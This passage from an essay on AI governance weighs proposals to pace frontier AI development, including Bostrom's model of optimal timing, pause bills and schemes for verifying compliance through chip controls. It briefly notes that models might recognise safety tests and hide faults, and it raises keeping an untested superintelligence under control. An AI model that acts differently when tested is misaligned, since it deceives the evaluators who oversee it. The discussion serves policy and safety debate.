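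The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the longer wait would not be enough. He had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the slower speed should have been 85, and that the driver needs to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the plan is too weak. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

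In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any partial ban on AI faces the same difficulty of deciding which systems to prohibit.

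David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written to suit itself. Critics who want stricter control also distrust the plan because of who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

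The suspicion is reasonable, since audits and risk assessments burden small companies more. But a wait after each frontier model hurts the leader most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports him on both points. A company looking out only for itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Legislators could settle much of the dispute by exempting companies far from the frontier and letting independent officials set the length of the wait.

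### The case against delay

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to someone less careful. Amodei gives this as a reason not to pause, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. This argument seems right for a delay of a few months, but it does not justify one of many years, which is why Lifland thinks a long slowdown would need an agreement with China.

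Delaying AI also delays any benefits it would bring. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might eventually prevent most of those deaths. If it prevented all of them, a 126-day delay would result in about 21 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.27 percentage points.

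Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case of this kind. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person now has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

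(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the danger over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), *m*₁ the rate after success (1 in 1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the danger. In his simplest model of timing, waiting is worthwhile until the risk of extinction has fallen to

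(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

His formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the danger | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research makes almost no progress, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are justified when the danger starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

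Under the model, people should go ahead even when the danger is still high. If research reduces the danger by 10 per cent a year, they should proceed once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent. This threshold also depends on how long a person has left to live. Someone with ten years left should accept a risk of 48 per cent, while someone with eighty should wait until it falls to 10 per cent.

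Bostrom also suggests moving fast until a superintelligent system exists, then pausing before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects safety to improve quickly for a few weeks or months and then more slowly, so he suggests keeping the pause short. His argument supports some kind of wait after training each new model, but the plan assumes that people can keep an untested superintelligence under control while they study it.

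Early or clumsy pauses could do harm. A pause might exempt the armed forces and so push AI research into military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in progress when it ended. The pause might also become permanent, or require a control system that gradually became tyrannical. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support a particular policy.

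The obvious objection to Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people alive now. Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. According to a note at the start of the online version, Bostrom had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it for later. He also told readers that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter.

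That second analysis could give a very different result. Someone who cares only about human survival would ignore ordinary deaths and weigh the danger of AI against the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and research reduces AI's danger by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, this takes about 38 years instead of nine.

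Some readers raised a narrower objection that applies even if only existing people count. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing medicine would make it worthwhile to wait much longer for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to outlive the wait. But he does not examine how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. If weaker AI could produce it, people might get much of the benefit without the risk of building superintelligence.

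### What each proposal would change

The proposals act on different parts of the problem, so each needs its own test of success:

| Proposal | What it would change | What would show that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-first invention | Strength of defence | Diseases spread less in protected buildings, and people install software fixes before attackers use the flaws |
| The employees' letter | Time to learn, if governments later use the tools | In a trial slowdown, outsiders catch a deliberate breach |
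| A wait after each new model | Time to learn | Testers find serious faults during the wait, and developers repair them before using the model for research |
| Evaluators inside companies | How much people learn in the time they have | They report problems that the company had missed or hidden |
| A ban on superintelligence | Number of actors, and time to learn | Inspectors confirm that nobody in any major country is training a forbidden system |

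A slower rise in test scores would be weak evidence for any of these. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, which is too imprecise to show the effect of a 14-day wait. Scores might also level off for reasons unrelated to policy. A series of waits in which testers found nothing would not be fully reassuring either, because the models might have recognised the tests. Evaluators could check this by secretly planting faults in some models and counting how many the testers find.

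The American bill would directly bind only companies subject to American law. It could reduce the number of actors considerably while the United States leads. But a lasting ban would need other countries to join, and each would want proof that the rest were complying.

### Checking that rivals keep their word

Inspectors have been checking limits on nuclear weapons for decades. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, and the plants that make them are usually large. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures the material at declared sites, seals containers, installs cameras and takes swabs that can reveal tiny traces of uranium. It aims to notice if a country diverts as little as eight kilograms of plutonium. Under the New START treaty, in force from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

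Nuclear inspections have failed when countries hid weapons work. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared work.

Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. Only a few factories can make them, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more. A data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a city, and its buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Governments could record who buys the chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Amodei supports, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location.

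The chips used to train AI models can also forecast the weather or serve customers. An inspector who finds 50,000 of them running therefore has to learn what they are computing, whereas a bomb's worth of plutonium outside a declared site is already a violation. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's record of the training. If 1 per cent of the chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method would not catch chips that the inspectors did not know about.

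A complete stop would be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development. Bostrom mentions a short pause by the United States and China in which inspectors confirm that the largest AI centres are idle, and an idle centre uses far less power. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would have to know which model each research team was using, and for what. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to learn this at a company that cooperates, but a rival government is unlikely to give foreign inspectors that much access.

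Limits on AI also become ineffective sooner than nuclear ones. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount required halved every year, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, which would be much easier to hide. Anyone who stole a finished model could copy it in hours without having to train one. Inspectors would therefore have to lower the limits regularly, and the agreement would provide only temporary safety.

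In 2025 Buterin suggested designing AI chips so that their use could be paused. Large AI machines would stop unless several international bodies renewed their permission each week. By withholding permission, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. Chips already in use have no such lock, and replacing them would take years, so governments would have to start well before they needed to slow anything down, as the employees' letter urged.
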